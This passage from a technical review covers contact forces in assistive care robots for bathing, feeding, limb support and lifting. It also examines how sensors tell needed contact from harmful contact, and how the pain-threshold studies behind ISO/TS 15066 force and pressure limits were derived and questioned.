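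SkinGrip avoids this problem by measuring closeness instead of force. The signal from its pads rises as the fingers tighten, and the robot adjusts the fingers to keep the signal near a threshold. Before the trials, Liu and colleagues set each person's threshold at the point where the fingers touched the whole limb and the person called the grip comfortable. This is a sensible way to find the needed contact for someone who can feel and describe the grip. It offers less protection against harmful contact, because once the fingers are tight, squeezing harder barely changes the signal.

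A much smaller robot has a similar trade-off. The device in Liu, Patil and colleagues (2022), *Characterization of a Meso-Scale Wearable Robot for Bathing Assistance*, weighs 63 g and crawls along the arm, pulling a loop of fabric behind it. It removed about 94% of the powder from one experimenter's forearm. Its weight puts only about 0.6 N on the skin, so most of the load probably comes from the fabric. In tests on a plastic pipe, tightening non-stretch fabrics improved the cleaning slightly but added so much friction that the robot got stuck. On a person, that friction would drag on the skin. Stretchy fabric cleaned better and didn't need to be mounted as tightly.

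### Learned washing movements

Robots can also copy the way people wash each other. In *High Fidelity Capture, Reconstruction, and Transfer of Human Demonstrations for Robot-Assisted Bathing*, Lakshmipathy, King and colleagues (2026) used gloves with 65 pressure pads each to record three clinicians washing six volunteers. They then had a soft robotic hand repeat a back wash on a mannequin at one-twentieth of the clinician's speed.

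When the robot copied only the clinician's movement, it pressed much harder than the clinician for most of the wash, and the mannequin shook. Small errors in the estimated shape of the mannequin's back were enough to break the contact or make it too strong. The researchers then put a pressure glove on the robot's hand and used a new controller, which moved the hand towards the body when the total pressure was below the clinician's and away when it was above. This brought the pressure much closer to the clinician's and nearly stopped the shaking.

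The new controller introduced a different danger. Friction sometimes curled the robot's fingers under, which kept the hand from reaching the target pressure. The controller responded to the low reading by driving the arm further into the mannequin. A reward for pressing hard enough could make a learned policy do the same whenever a sensor misses part of the contact. Lakshmipathy and colleagues added a time limit for reaching the target so that the robot doesn't push indefinitely. They do not consider the system ready for people, mainly because it assumes the body keeps still.

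Judging a wash only by whether the robot finished it also hides bad contact. *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human–Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (He, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested robots on touching, pushing and scrubbing the arm or abdomen of a simulated person with soft tissue and joints that move when pushed. One system, in which a language model chose from a set of scripted movements, completed 102 of 140 trials (72.9%). Only 79 of these, or 56.4% of all trials, also involved the correct body region and stayed within the force limit.

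He and colleagues set that limit at 35 N for the arm and 21 N for the abdomen, which is 35% of the loads at which healthy adults reported pain. Both figures are higher than the 20 N stop in the washcloth trials. A second system, in which language and vision models planned the movement, made lighter and steadier contact but finished only 27.9% of trials. A third, a general-purpose robot policy with no extra training for care, completed one trial, which failed the checks. The researchers tuned the simulated tissue to match pushes on a medical manikin, so the benchmark is better evidence of which robots press too hard on a manikin than of which would hurt a person.

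### Feeding in front of the mouth

Feeding needs much lower force limits, but only for part of the task. In *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues set three limits for one robot-held fork. The robot may push with up to about 50 N while picking up food, but it stops at 1 N while approaching the face and at 4 N during other movements.

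A fork needs the high force limit to pierce firm food, but on the way to the face it should not touch anything until the person takes the bite. The limits differ by a factor of about 50, so the software must switch between them reliably. If the food limit were still active near the face, the robot could push the fork into a cheek with enough force to pierce firm food. The researchers point out that their limits are far below the maximum forces in standards for industrial robots, which is reassuring but does not show that 1 N is safe at the eye.

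Five people with motor impairments and one community researcher, a man with quadriplegia who had helped develop the system, each used the robot to eat a meal. The robot brought the fork to a usable position for 94% of one participant's bites and 100% of the others'. Four of the five participants and the community researcher felt confident they would remain safe.

The community researcher then ate ten meals with the robot at home over five days. In some lighting, the robot detected his face so unreliably that he did not want it to approach by itself, for fear it would come near his eyes. Once, a caregiver put a cap on his head to stop reflections from his forehead. At other times, he steered the fork to his mouth himself, which let him keep eating. A force limit could not have reassured him, because it reacts only after the fork has touched something.

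The two commercial feeding arms that Nanavati and colleagues compare, Obi and Neater Eater, have fewer sensors. Both stand on a table and follow movements that the user or caregiver can adjust. Neither locates the face or plans a path around obstacles, and only Obi can detect a collision. The user can stop and restart both. Such devices have improved people's mental and physical well-being, but most earlier models have left the market. Nanavati and colleagues suggest that fixed movements may be one reason, because they led to dropped food, failed pickups and neck strain. A device that always stops short of the mouth avoids pressing on the lips but can hurt the user's neck.

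Nanavati and colleagues also worked with a user to list what can go wrong during a meal. The user may cough or take half a bite, food may fall off the fork, and the robot may hit an object or stop too far from the face. Staff had to step in physically during most of the first six meals, as many as six times in one meal, for instance to move a plate or straighten the fork. Most of these faults would make the person miss a bite, but a cough is more serious if the fork is already at the lips.

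### Expected contact inside the mouth

Some people cannot lean forward to take food from a fork, so the robot has to put the food in their mouth. An early planner, described in *Balancing Efficiency and Comfort in Robot-Assisted Bite Transfer* (2021), treated the mouth as a rigid tube that the food should pass through without collision. This rules out paths that a real mouth would allow, because lips and cheeks give way. In a trial with six non-disabled people, planning for both comfort and efficiency worked better than planning for either alone.

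Shaikewitz, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *In-Mouth Robotic Bite Transfer with Visual and Haptic Sensing*, instead made the fork yield to contact. Their controller measures the force f on the fork and changes the robot's push by

correction = k_P·f + k_I·∫f dt

The first term responds to the current force and the second to force that persists. As the fork enters the mouth, k_P is 7 and k_I is 20 per second. If the tongue pushes the fork with a steady 0.5 N, the correction is 3.5 N at once and grows by 10 N per second, so the fork moves away quickly. As the fork leaves, the constants in the direction of travel fall to 2 and 1, so the same force produces a correction of 1 N that grows by 0.5 N per second. The robot has to resist more here because the person pulls the food off with their teeth or lips, and the fork would stay in the mouth if it yielded fully to that pull. It still yields easily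 up, down and sideways.

Eleven able-bodied people tried several versions with eight foods. The version with separate settings for entry and exit delivered 62 of 66 bites, compared with 59 for a version that yielded more throughout and 63 for one that yielded less throughout. These differences are too small to show which version feeds people most reliably, but participants preferred the separate settings overall. With firm foods such as carrots, they preferred the stiffer version because the food was easier to pull off. The most yielding version moved jerkily, which may explain why people failed to take the bite more often with it.

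The robot registered a vertical force above 0.3 N as a bite and then withdrew. It aborted its motion if the total force exceeded 3 N, a level the researchers describe as mild contact. Whether 3 N is mild depends on what touches the mouth, since it produces 30 kPa through 1 cm² of a spoon's rounded back but 3,000 kPa through fork tips with a total area of 1 mm².

*Simulating Safe Bite Transfer in Robot-Assisted Feeding* (2025) uses a soft simulated head with a moving jaw to look for spoon movements with less contact force. It measures both the peak force and the total over time, since light contact can become uncomfortable if it lasts. These measures can conflict, as when a slow transfer at 0.5 N for 4 seconds totals 2 N·s, while a quick one at 2 N for 0.8 seconds totals 1.6 N·s but has a peak four times as high. The study also averages the force over all contact points at each moment, which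 can hide the contact most likely to hurt. If the spoon presses on one point with 5 N and on nine others with 0.1 N each, the average is only about 0.6 N.

### When the fork should withdraw

Treating every contact as a bite fails when someone uses their tongue to move the fork. Jenamani, Stabile and colleagues (2024), in *Feel the Bite*, distinguish four kinds of contact and match the robot's response to each:

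| Contact | Likely cause | Robot's response |
|---|---|---|
| Bump outside the mouth | Error in sensing or control | Continues gently towards its goal |
| Tongue pushing the utensil | The person is guiding the food | Yields, and remembers the new position |
| Sudden push inside the mouth | Muscle spasm | Yields and moves with the head |
| Bite | The person is taking the food | Withdraws |

How the robot should respond to a spasm during feeding depends on whether the utensil is already in the person's mouth. If the head jerks forward before the utensil reaches the mouth, the robot should pull back. Once the utensil is inside, pulling back against a moving jaw could injure the person, so the robot should follow the movement. Stopping is also risky, because the spasm pushes the mouth onto a rigid, stationary fork.

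Fourteen people without mobility limitations tested these responses by moving the food with their tongue and imitating spasms. They were least satisfied with a robot that treated any contact as a bite and withdrew at once. A robot that responded to bites but not to spasms produced significantly higher peak forces during the imitated spasms than one that yielded. The researchers told the robot which kind of contact was occurring, so the results show the value of responding correctly, and a robot that misidentified the contact would do worse.

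Jenamani and colleagues then tested their feeding system with 13 people who need help eating, including people with spinal cord injury, multiple sclerosis and cerebral palsy. Nine could not lean forward to take food held in front of the mouth. Participants rated the system as safe and comfortable. Of the four who could try both methods, some preferred having food placed inside the mouth because it took less effort, while one consistently preferred to lean forward and position the food herself.

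The target zone differed from person to person. One man could bite only with his left molars, and a utensil pressing on his tongue could make him gag. The tongue contact that another person uses to guide a fork would therefore be harmful for him. Two people with small mouth openings asked for different utensils. One participant called the robot a little too fast and another called it too slow. No single setting for force, place and speed would have suited everyone, even though they all needed help with the same task.

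This is stronger evidence than a trial with healthy volunteers, but the sessions were short, with three bites in each trial. That is too few to estimate how often a rare spasm or a misread bite would hurt someone over thousands of meals.

### Supporting the weight of an arm

Washing often involves repositioning the person so that the robot can reach the skin. In *Manip4Care* (2025), a robot moves the person's arm between rounds of wiping. When the arm stayed still, the wiping robot could not reach its target from some positions, and it cleaned little of the arm on average. Holding a limb takes more force than wiping it. When the clinicians in the glove recordings used both hands, most of the high pressures came from the hand that steadied the body.

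When a robot holds up a limp, horizontal arm with one support under the wrist and another under the elbow, the arm's weight sets a minimum for the force the robot must apply. Standard body-segment tables put the upper arm at about 2.8% of body mass and the forearm and hand together at about 2.2%. In a 70 kg person, that is about 20 N for the upper arm and 15 N for the forearm and hand.

1. The forearm and hand balance at a point about 68% of the way from elbow to wrist. The wrist support therefore carries 68% of their weight, or about 10.5 N, and the elbow support carries the other 5 N.
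2. The upper arm balances about 44% of the way from shoulder to elbow. This adds about 8.5 N to the elbow support, while the shoulder carries the rest.
3. The elbow support carries about 13.5 N in all, and the robot carries about 24 N.

If the robot were set to stop at 10 N, it would halt before it had lifted the arm. A penalty of 3 points for each newton above 10 N would take 42 points off its score at every step, so it might score best by leaving the arm where it was. Even for someone who weighs 50 kg, the robot has to support about 17 N, which is still above 10 N.

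Less force is not always better. If the robot held the arm only at the wrist and the elbow stayed straight, it would carry about 19 N, instead of 24 N with two supports. But the whole load would then rest on the wrist, and the elbow would have to resist bending, so two supports are probably more comfortable. The contact area matters even more. A padded support of 50 cm² under the elbow exerts a pressure of 2.7 kPa, while an edge of 1 cm² carrying the same load exerts 135 kPa. This is why the policies in *Assistive Gym* that lifted with the thin edge of the scoop did so badly.

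The next table compares the force in this example with the limits from the bathing and feeding trials.

| Task | Contact site | Typical force | Limit | Basis for the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washing a limb with a cloth | Arm or leg | Under 6 N on average | Stop at 20 N | A large, soft cloth spreads the load |
| Feeding in front of the mouth | Lips and teeth | Near zero before the bite | Stop at 1 N | Far below industrial limits |
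| Feeding inside the mouth | Lips, tongue and teeth | 0.3 N counts as a bite | Stop at 3 N | The researchers judged 3 N to be mild |
| Supporting a limp arm (70 kg person) | Under the elbow and wrist | About 24 N in total | Must be above 24 N | The weight of the arm |

For repositioning, a designer could penalise departures from the expected load instead of all force above a low threshold:

penalty = β·max(0, |f − w| − m)

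Here w is the expected load and m is a margin for normal variation. With w = 24 N and m = 5 N, the robot can carry between 19 and 29 N without a penalty. At 40 N, the person's arm may be caught on something or the shoulder may have reached its limit. At 10 N, the arm may be slipping off. A low reading can also mean the person is helping to lift, so the robot would need to check the arm's position before pushing harder.

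This term does not protect the joints, because a robot can carry exactly 24 N and still turn a stiff shoulder too far. He and colleagues measure how close each of the simulated person's joints comes to its limit. That measure would be a useful second cost term, but it would have to use each care recipient's own range of movement.

### Lifting the whole body

A 60 kg person being lifted presses down on the robot's arms with about 600 N, 30 times the force at which the robot stops during washing. Spread over 800 cm² of padded forearm, the load averages 7.5 kPa. If most of it rests on 40 cm² behind the knees and under the back, the pressure approaches 150 kPa. A force limit cannot distinguish these two lifts because the total force is the same in both.

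RIKEN, a Japanese research institute, and its partners built several robots for lifting people. RIBA (2009) could lift a person weighing up to 61 kg between a bed and a wheelchair. RIBA-II (2011) raised the limit to 80 kg and could also lift someone from the floor. ROBEAR (2015) had the same limit and a lighter body. RIBA-II and ROBEAR had rubber touch sensors that can measure where the person's weight rests and how much there is, and a cost function for lifting needs both measurements.

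These robots were much stronger than AIREC, which lifted a 15 kg dummy. However, they relied on a caregiver to direct them, while AIREC worked alone. A caregiver can see a trapped hand or a pained face and stop the lift. A robot working alone has to detect such problems itself, and lifting a dummy doesn't test whether it does.

The safety stop also has to work differently in a lift. A feeding robot that detects too much force can usually move away from the person, and a dressing robot can let go of the sleeve. During a lift, letting go would drop the person, and freezing would leave them hanging on whatever edge triggered the stop. The safest response is probably to lower the person slowly onto the nearest surface, which requires the robot to keep applying hundreds of newtons after the stop triggers.

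## Sensing experiments on telling needed from harmful contact

A simulator gives a cost function the location and size of every contact, but a physical robot has to infer them, usually from a camera and one force sensor. The review *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) finds that most robots now in care homes do little or no physical handling. It treats safe touch sensing as a precondition for dressing, feeding and transfers.

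### What a wrist sensor measures

A wrist force sensor sits between the robot's last joint and its gripper. It measures force in three directions and torque, or twisting force, about three axes. Everything beyond the sensor contributes to the reading:

reading = weight of gripper and tool + force that accelerates them + pull of the cloth + push from the person

An 8 N change in the sensor reading could mean that the sleeve tightened, that the person pushed the tool away, or that the robot turned a 600 g tool on its side. Turning the tool moves about 6 N of weight from one axis of the sensor to another, which changes the reading by about 8 N in all. Software can subtract a tool's known weight, but a washcloth that soaks up 200 ml of water adds another 2 N.

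A force sensor at the wrist does not detect contact farther up the arm. If the robot's elbow leans on the person's chest during a wash, the sensor still measures only the force at the sponge. Some robots estimate force from the torques in their joints, which is noisier. *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions* used this method and smoothed the readings by averaging each one with earlier ones. Smoothing removes noise but also hides sudden changes. If each new reading gets a weight of 30% and the true force jumps from 4 to 20 N, the first smoothed value after the jump is only 8.8 N.

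Even a perfect sensor reading can be ambiguous. For example, when a robot pulls a sleeve along the forearm, the reading may be the same whether or not the cuff has hooked on the thumb.

| | Safe pull | Snag on the thumb |
|---|---|---|
| Force at the wrist | 8 N | 8 N |
| Skin that carries the load | 200 cm² of forearm | 1 cm² of thumb |
| Average load on that skin | 0.4 kPa, mostly shear | 80 kPa, mostly pressure |
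| Force after another centimetre | 8 N | 12 N |

A penalty of 3 points for each newton above 10 N is zero in both cases. Lowering the threshold to 5 N makes it 9 points in both. No threshold on the current force can separate the two cases, but what happens over the next centimetre of movement can.

### Recognising a snag from the force record

*Data-Driven Haptic Perception for Robot-Assisted Dressing* tested whether the history of the force alone is enough to identify the outcome of a dressing attempt. A robot pulled a hospital gown along the forearms of 12 people, 30 times each. The person's hand missed the sleeve, caught on it or went through. The researchers trained hidden Markov models, which describe a signal as passing through a series of unseen stages, to tell these outcomes apart from the force at the robot's hand.

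Collecting hundreds of pulls for every garment would be slow, but *Haptic Data Simulation for Robot-Assisted Dressing* needed only two or three real trials with one person. The researchers adjusted a simulator until its forces matched those trials, generated many more examples with added noise, and trained the models on them. The models classified 92.83% of outcomes correctly for people outside the training data. That is good for so little real data, but it covers only one gown and one simple movement, and the accuracy figure does not distinguish missed snags from false alarms.

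### Inferring the force on the body

In *What does the person feel?*, Erickson, Clegg and colleagues (2017) tried to infer a full map of the forces on a limb, which shows where the force acts, unlike a label such as "caught". At each time step, their neural network took nine numbers from the robot's hand (force, torque and velocity, each in three directions), combined them with a memory of earlier steps, and returned hundreds of force values across the body.

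Erickson and colleagues tested the method in simulation, on pulling a gown onto an arm and shorts onto a leg. The estimated maps looked similar to the true ones and stayed accurate when the limb rotated, but they got worse when the robot moved faster than it had in training. The researchers left open how well the method would work with real people.

Nine numbers are not enough to determine hundreds of forces, because many patterns of load produce the same pull at the gripper. The network's memory narrows the possibilities, but the network still has to infer the forces from patterns that were common in training, so it is most likely to be wrong about a rare snag.

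*Deep Haptic Model Predictive Control for Robot-Assisted Dressing* built on this work. The later force filter for dressing predicts a simpler quantity, the force at the robot's gripper, which Sun and colleagues use to approximate the force on the body. The filter's very small errors therefore show only that it predicts the gripper reading well, and that reading is 8 N for both the safe pull and the snag in the table.

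Wang, Held and Erickson (2022), in *Visual Haptic Reasoning*, used a depth camera instead of a force sensor. One network predicts which points on the body the cloth touches, and another predicts the force at each point from the cloth's shape and the gripper's movement. They trained both in simulation, with 100 body shapes.

| Simulated task | Average error per point | Error as share of mean force | Error when guessing one constant force |
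|---|---|---|---|
| Dressing | 0.188 N | 33% | 0.555 N |
| Bathing | 0.028 N | 34% | 0.059 N |

The networks extract useful information from the images. They were better at detecting contact than at measuring it, with detection scores of 0.93 for dressing and 0.95 for bathing, where 1 is perfect. But a model trained on dressing, bathing and dishwashing did slightly worse than a constant guess when the cloth moved over unfamiliar blocks and spheres. Camera noise of 3 mm also raised the dressing error by about a third.

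These maps would also be a problem for a pressure cost because Wang and colleagues spread each contact force in the training data over all visible points within about 3 cm. On a flat surface, that is a disc of roughly 30 cm². A seam that presses with 5 N on 1 cm² causes 50 kPa, but spreading the force over the disc lowers the average to under 2 kPa. The networks also predict only the force straight into the skin, so a shear cost could not use them.

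Wang and colleagues then ran the networks on a real robot with a medical manikin and a silicone arm. The predictions looked plausible, with higher forces where a sleeve briefly snagged on the hand. The researchers could not check the predicted forces because fitting the manikin with a dense array of force sensors was too difficult. The error of about a third was therefore measured only in simulation, with cloth on a motionless body, and could be much larger on a person.

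More recent dressing systems have not solved this problem. Researchers developing the Force-Modulated policy found that a small change in elbow angle under the sleeve can cause a snag that the camera does not show. *Wearing A Coat* uses a live simulation to compute the garment's state, but someone has to supply the coat's mass, stiffness and friction against the wearer. Damp skin could make the friction value wrong without any visible change.

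### Sensors that locate the contact

A robot can also locate the body before pressing on it. Erickson and colleagues used copper pads for dressing and bathing that track a limb through cloth more than 100 times a second, so the robot can follow a moving arm before any force builds up. They trained the network on one person's arm and leg, and it worked on other people. The pads help with the target zone because the software can estimate where the limb is under a sleeve, but they don't measure how hard the cloth is pulling.

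Tactile skins cover more of the robot. *PrioriTouch* put pressure-sensitive patches along a robot arm, each of which reports the place and size of a contact. The controller can then apply a separate cost to each body part b:

cost(b) = max(0, f(b) − limit(b))

Here f(b) is the largest single contact force on that part. Two 9 N contacts on the abdomen therefore count as 9 N, and a 10 N limit would allow them even though they total 18 N.

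A robot's skin shows where contact occurs on the robot, but not where it occurs on the person. To tell whether a patch is pressing on the abdomen or the ribs, the software also needs the person's pose, which an overhead camera estimated in the trial. If that estimate is off by a few centimetres, the software can apply the wrong limit to a correctly measured force.

In simulated bathing with contact on seven body regions, PrioriTouch exceeded the limits significantly less often than a controller with fixed priorities or one that always dealt with the largest excess first. Eight people without visible mobility limitations then tried the robot, and seven preferred PrioriTouch to the largest-excess-first controller. Average comfort was high for both (4.82 and 4.65 out of 5). Because both methods used the skin, the trial provides evidence about how to rank contacts but little evidence about how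 much the skin helps.

Other recent skins detect deliberate touch signals. *Robot Tactile Gesture Recognition Based on Full-body Modular E-skin* (2025) fits an industrial arm with 2,112 sensing points so that a worker can control it by touch. *Tactile-Based Human Intent Recognition for Robot Assistive Navigation* (2025) uses a skin to read a person's grasp and steer a mobility robot. Users in a pilot study preferred this to voice or joystick control. Similar hardware could measure harmful contact, but a contact cost needs accurate force measurements, which gesture recognition does not require.

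### Intended and accidental contact

Much of the research on classifying contact involves people and robots sharing a task, and the goal is to determine whether a person touched the robot on purpose. *The path towards contact-based physical human-robot interaction* (2024) describes a method that combines force at the robot's hand with motor currents, so that the robot stops after a collision and yields to a deliberate push. *A Data-Driven Approach for Contact Detection, Classification and Reaction* (2021) classifies contact with recurrent neural networks, which process signals over time. Its robot moves away from accidental contact.

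A care robot needs to distinguish needed contact from harmful contact, which is different from distinguishing intended contact from accidental contact. A planned pull on a sleeve can bend a stiff thumb backwards, and an accidental brush against a knee may do no harm. A care recipient who deliberately pushes the sponge may want it to move along the arm or to go away.

Care also involves kinds of contact that are hard to classify. *A Distributed Multi-Modal Sensing Approach for Human Activity Recognition* (2026) combines touch and motion data and finds that pulling, squeezing and pushing, which involve prolonged contact, are harder to recognise. Most of its errors were delays, which its developers consider less serious than wrong labels. That seems right for a worker signalling to a robot, but if the force during a snag rises by 8 N per second, a half-second delay adds 4 N.

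Robots without a skin have further trouble interpreting contact. *Multi-Class Human/Object Detection on Robot Manipulators using Proprioceptive Sensing* (2025) tries to distinguish people from soft and hard objects using the robot's own signals, and warns that hard parts of the body can pass for objects. Shins and elbows are likely examples. In *SafePR* (2025), a network identified with 84% accuracy which of seven robot parts had collided, with the robot in a posture that was not in the training data. This helps in choosing an escape movement, but an error rate of about one in six is high if the wrong movement presses harder on a trapped person.

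The best evidence from a care task comes from feeding. Jenamani and colleagues recorded 3,072 contacts with six people without mobility limitations and trained a classifier to distinguish the four kinds of contact their feeding robot responds to. The classifier uses force readings and points on the face from the first 100 milliseconds of contact. The table gives its F1 score, which is high only if the classifier finds most contacts of each kind and rarely mislabels them.

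| Test | Force and vision | Force only | Vision only |
|---|---|---|---|
| New contacts from the same six people | 0.903 | 0.857 | 0.860 |
| A person left out of training | 0.872 | 0.834 | 0.649 |
| Less controlled study with 14 people | 0.719 | 0.675 | 0.326 |
| The same study, after retraining on each person | 0.772 | 0.697 | 0.605 |

The second figure, 0.719, is probably a better guide to home use than the first, 0.903. Jenamani and colleagues also changed the robot between the two studies, so unfamiliar people were not the only cause of the drop. Retraining took about ten examples of each kind of contact per person. For a care recipient with spasms, that could mean recording ten real spasms with a utensil in the mouth.

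All these scores come from people who imitated spasms. The care recipients' later ratings of the system do not measure how often it recognised a contact correctly. The classifier also needs 100 milliseconds of data to label a contact, and a head jerking forward at 30 cm per second travels 3 cm in that time.

### Signals from the person

The care recipient can often report harm that the sensors miss. PrioriTouch turns a remark such as "my stomach hurts a bit" into a small reduction in the force limit for the abdomen. In a separate test with 11 people aged 21 to 28, ten preferred describing the discomfort to stating a force change in newtons, and they found it less demanding.

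After a complaint, the robot retracts and tests new priorities on a simulated copy of the scene before it touches the person again. This took 52 seconds on average at first and about 30 seconds later. Using a simulation avoids experimenting on someone who has just been hurt, but a person who complains often would spend much of the wash waiting.

Speech is slow compared with how fast force can build during a snag. If someone takes 1.5 seconds to notice the pain and say "stop", a force that climbs by 8 N per second has risen by 12 N. Speech also doesn't work for people who cannot speak clearly, including anyone with a fork in their mouth. A stop button is less ambiguous, but pressing it takes a free hand and enough strength, and a dressing robot may be holding the person's arm in a sleeve. Neither method helps someone who cannot feel the contact or report pain.

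A camera that detects winces would let people signal pain without deliberate action. Jenamani and colleagues track points on the face, but to find the mouth and classify contact, not to detect pain. Those points alone gave an F1 score of 0.326 in their less controlled study, which suggests caution. A wince can also look like other movements, such as squinting when water runs into the eyes, and some people's faces move little even in severe pain. Silence and a calm face are therefore poor evidence that a force is acceptable, and a cost function that lowers its penalty on force whenever nobody complains would put the people least able to object at the greatest risk.

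### What sensing errors do to the cost

Suppose an alarm detects harmful contact, and each alarm costs the robot β points in training. A safe step of care earns a points, and a harmful step earns g more because forcing the sleeve is faster. The alarm goes off in a share q of harmful steps and, wrongly, in a share p of safe ones. The average scores are then:

- safe care: a − pβ
- harmful care: a + g − qβ
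- no contact: 0

The robot learns safe care only if that score is the highest, which requires

g/(q − p) < β < a/p

With a = 10, g = 5, q = 0.9 and p = 0.1, any penalty weight β between 6.25 and 100 works. With a poor sensor, say q = 0.6 and p = 0.5, β would have to be above 50 to discourage harm and below 20 to keep the robot from avoiding contact. No weight meets both conditions, so the designer needs a better sensor.

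This calculation assumes that errors occur at random, but many are systematic. If the wrist sensor never detects the robot's elbow on the chest, q is zero for that contact and no value of β can discourage it. Training may even encourage it, because a policy penalized for force at the sponge can improve its score by moving some of the load to the elbow, where the cost function does not count it. The training cost can then fall while harm rises, and only a separate measurement, for instance on a manikin with its own sensors, would reveal this.

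A constraint has the same weakness. Suppose the force estimate can be wrong by a third in either direction. With a limit of 20 N, the real force can reach 30 N when the estimate is too low. The designer can lower the limit to about 13 N to keep the real force within 20 N, but when the estimate is too high, the robot then stops at a real force of 10 N, which is too little if the skin needs 12 N to come clean.

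False alarms also matter because most contact in care is harmless. Suppose a robot pulls on 2,000 sleeves, 100 of them snag, and a detector classifies 93% of snags and 93% of good pulls correctly. It catches 93 snags and misses 7, but it also flags 133 good pulls, so more than half of its alarms are false. The time lost depends on how the robot responds. The false alarms take up less than five minutes in total if it only holds still for two seconds each time to check whether the force falls, but almost two hours if it retracts for 52 seconds each time.

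## Pain measurements on healthy adults and the industrial limits built on them

Even a robot that measures every contact perfectly needs a threshold to compare its measurements with. Designers of care robots often start from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2016 for industrial robots that work next to people without a fence. It limits force and pressure at 29 points on the body, from the forehead to the calf. The pressure limits come from a single experiment at the University of Mainz, and the force limits from a review of older literature.

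### The Mainz experiment

In *Kollaborierende Roboter* (2014), Muttray, Melia and colleagues tested 100 healthy people aged 18 to 66 for DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's accident insurers. Of these, 57 were men and 40 worked in the metal industry. The researchers measured each person at the 29 points in three rounds.

DGUV's *Pain threshold map* describes measurements in which a machine pressed a square plunger with rounded edges, 14 mm on each side, into the skin while supports such as vacuum mattresses held the body part still. The force rose by 2 to 5 N per second. The subject pressed a button when the feeling of pressure first turned into pain. The equipment recorded the total force and the pressure across the plunger's face.

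Pain thresholds varied widely between subjects. At the chewing muscle, the median was 15 N, with a 10th percentile of 9 N and a 90th percentile of 26 N. At the index fingertip of the weaker hand, the median was 58 N, and the same percentiles were 35 and 102 N. Men and metal workers had higher thresholds, while age made little difference among these subjects.

In 12,047 measurements, the pressing left only 16 small bruises, on 10 people. All appeared in the second round or later, which may mean that repeated pressing can bruise tissue that tolerates a single press, but 16 cases are too few to tell. DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* concludes that the thresholds are safe limits for healthy people but "cannot readily be transferred to sick people".

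### From pain thresholds to limits

DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), an information sheet for manufacturers, contains the same table of limits as ISO/TS 15066. Its pressure limits are the third quartile of the pain thresholds measured in the Mainz study, so about three in four subjects would already have reported pain at that pressure. A limit meant to spare nearly everyone would have to come from the low end of the distribution, for instance the 5th percentile.

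DGUV's research institute based the force limits on 180 published sources instead. These limits refer to injuries too slight for the lowest grade of the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which accident researchers use to rate severity, so they can be well above the onset of pain. The force limit for the face is 65 N, more than four times the median force at which the small plunger began to cause pain in the chewing muscle. The pressure limit is meant to cover contact with small, hard objects like the plunger.

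A robot has to respect both limits at once. Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, set out how they combine. For a contact area A, a pressure limit p and a force limit F, the largest permitted force is

min(p·A, F)

For the forearm muscle, the pressure limit p is 180 N/cm² (1,800 kPa) and the force limit F is 160 N. If the pressure is even, a hard corner that touches 0.5 cm² of skin may press with up to 90 N. Above about 0.9 cm², the 160 N force limit applies regardless of contact area.

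These numbers apply to quasi-static contact, in which the robot squeezes a body part against something fixed, such as a hand against a tabletop. ISO/TS 15066 doubles both limits for transient contact, in which the robot strikes a body part that can recoil, so the forearm limit rises to 320 N. DGUV took the factor of two from older studies, which had found ratios of two or more. The doubling does not apply to the skull and face, and DGUV tells designers to lay out the workplace so that the robot cannot touch the head.

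### Later measurements

A Fraunhofer institute in Magdeburg and the city's university then ran three follow-up studies for DGUV. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) combines the results, about 29,000 measurements on 112 people of working age. The measurements cover all of the 29 points except the neck muscle, which the project's physicians ruled out because nerves that control vital functions run close to it.

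In the clamping tests, an operator slowly cranked a probe into the skin until the subject released it with a switch. In the impact tests, a pendulum struck the same spot slightly faster each time until the subject said "stop". The probe was either a copy of the Mainz plunger or a foam pad 3 cm across. Subjects wore sleep masks and headphones so that they would not tense their muscles just before the load arrived.

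Han, Park and colleagues (2022) tested 40 healthy men aged 20 to 29 in South Korea at all 29 points (*Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*). They recorded the load at which pain began, then kept pressing until each man could bear no more. The table compares their third quartiles with the ISO limits and the limits that Behrens and colleagues propose. All values are for clamping, with force in newtons followed by pressure in N/cm².

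| Site | ISO/TS 15066 | Behrens and colleagues, proposed limit | Han and colleagues, pain onset | Han and colleagues, maximum bearable pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chewing muscle | 65 / 110 | 40 / 40 | 36 / 23 | 110 / 118 |
| Breastbone | 140 / 120 | 80 / 50 | 50 / 39 | 246 / 179 |
| Abdominal muscle | 110 / 140 | 60 / 50 | 37 / 39 | 149 / 167 |
| Forearm muscle | 160 / 180 | 100 / 50 | 45 / 70 | 236 / 346 |
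| Palm, weaker hand | 140 / 260 | 150 / 60 | 84 / 88 | 395 / 273 |
| Thigh muscle | 220 / 250 | 140 / 70 | 87 / 71 | 261 / 267 |

In the Korean data, pain began below the ISO limit at every point except the fingertip of the weaker hand, where the force was slightly above it. The load at maximum bearable pain was above the ISO limit everywhere except at the pelvic bone, where the force was 2 N below it. The ISO limits therefore fall between the load at which most of these young men began to feel pain and the load that most of them could not bear, a range that "no pain" describes poorly.

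Han and colleagues instead suggest basing limits on maximum bearable pain, because robots could then work faster and injuries in their trial were rare and minor. Behrens and colleagues also ask whether a limit at pain onset is too strict, citing early findings that bruising and swelling begin at about three times the load at which pain begins. Looser limits might be worth debating for a factory collision that happens once a year, but they would be terrible for a robot that washes someone every morning.

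### Doubts about the Mainz pressures

The largest disagreement concerns pressure. Behrens and Pliske tested a control group of 11 people with the same plunger shape the Mainz study used. The forces at pain onset were fairly similar, but the Mainz pressures were much higher, especially where soft tissue covers the bone. At the abdominal muscle, 90% of the Mainz thresholds were below 335 N/cm². Behrens and colleagues point out that this pressure over 1 cm² of the plunger would require 335 N, but the Mainz team reported a force of only 36 N.

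Comparison with the impact tests raises the same doubt. If the Mainz pressures are right, a brief blow to the abdomen starts to hurt at about 0.4 times the pressure at which a slow squeeze does. In the Fraunhofer data alone, the ratio is 1.3 at the abdomen and above 1 at every other site. Behrens and Pliske strongly recommend replacing the Mainz pressures in future standards.

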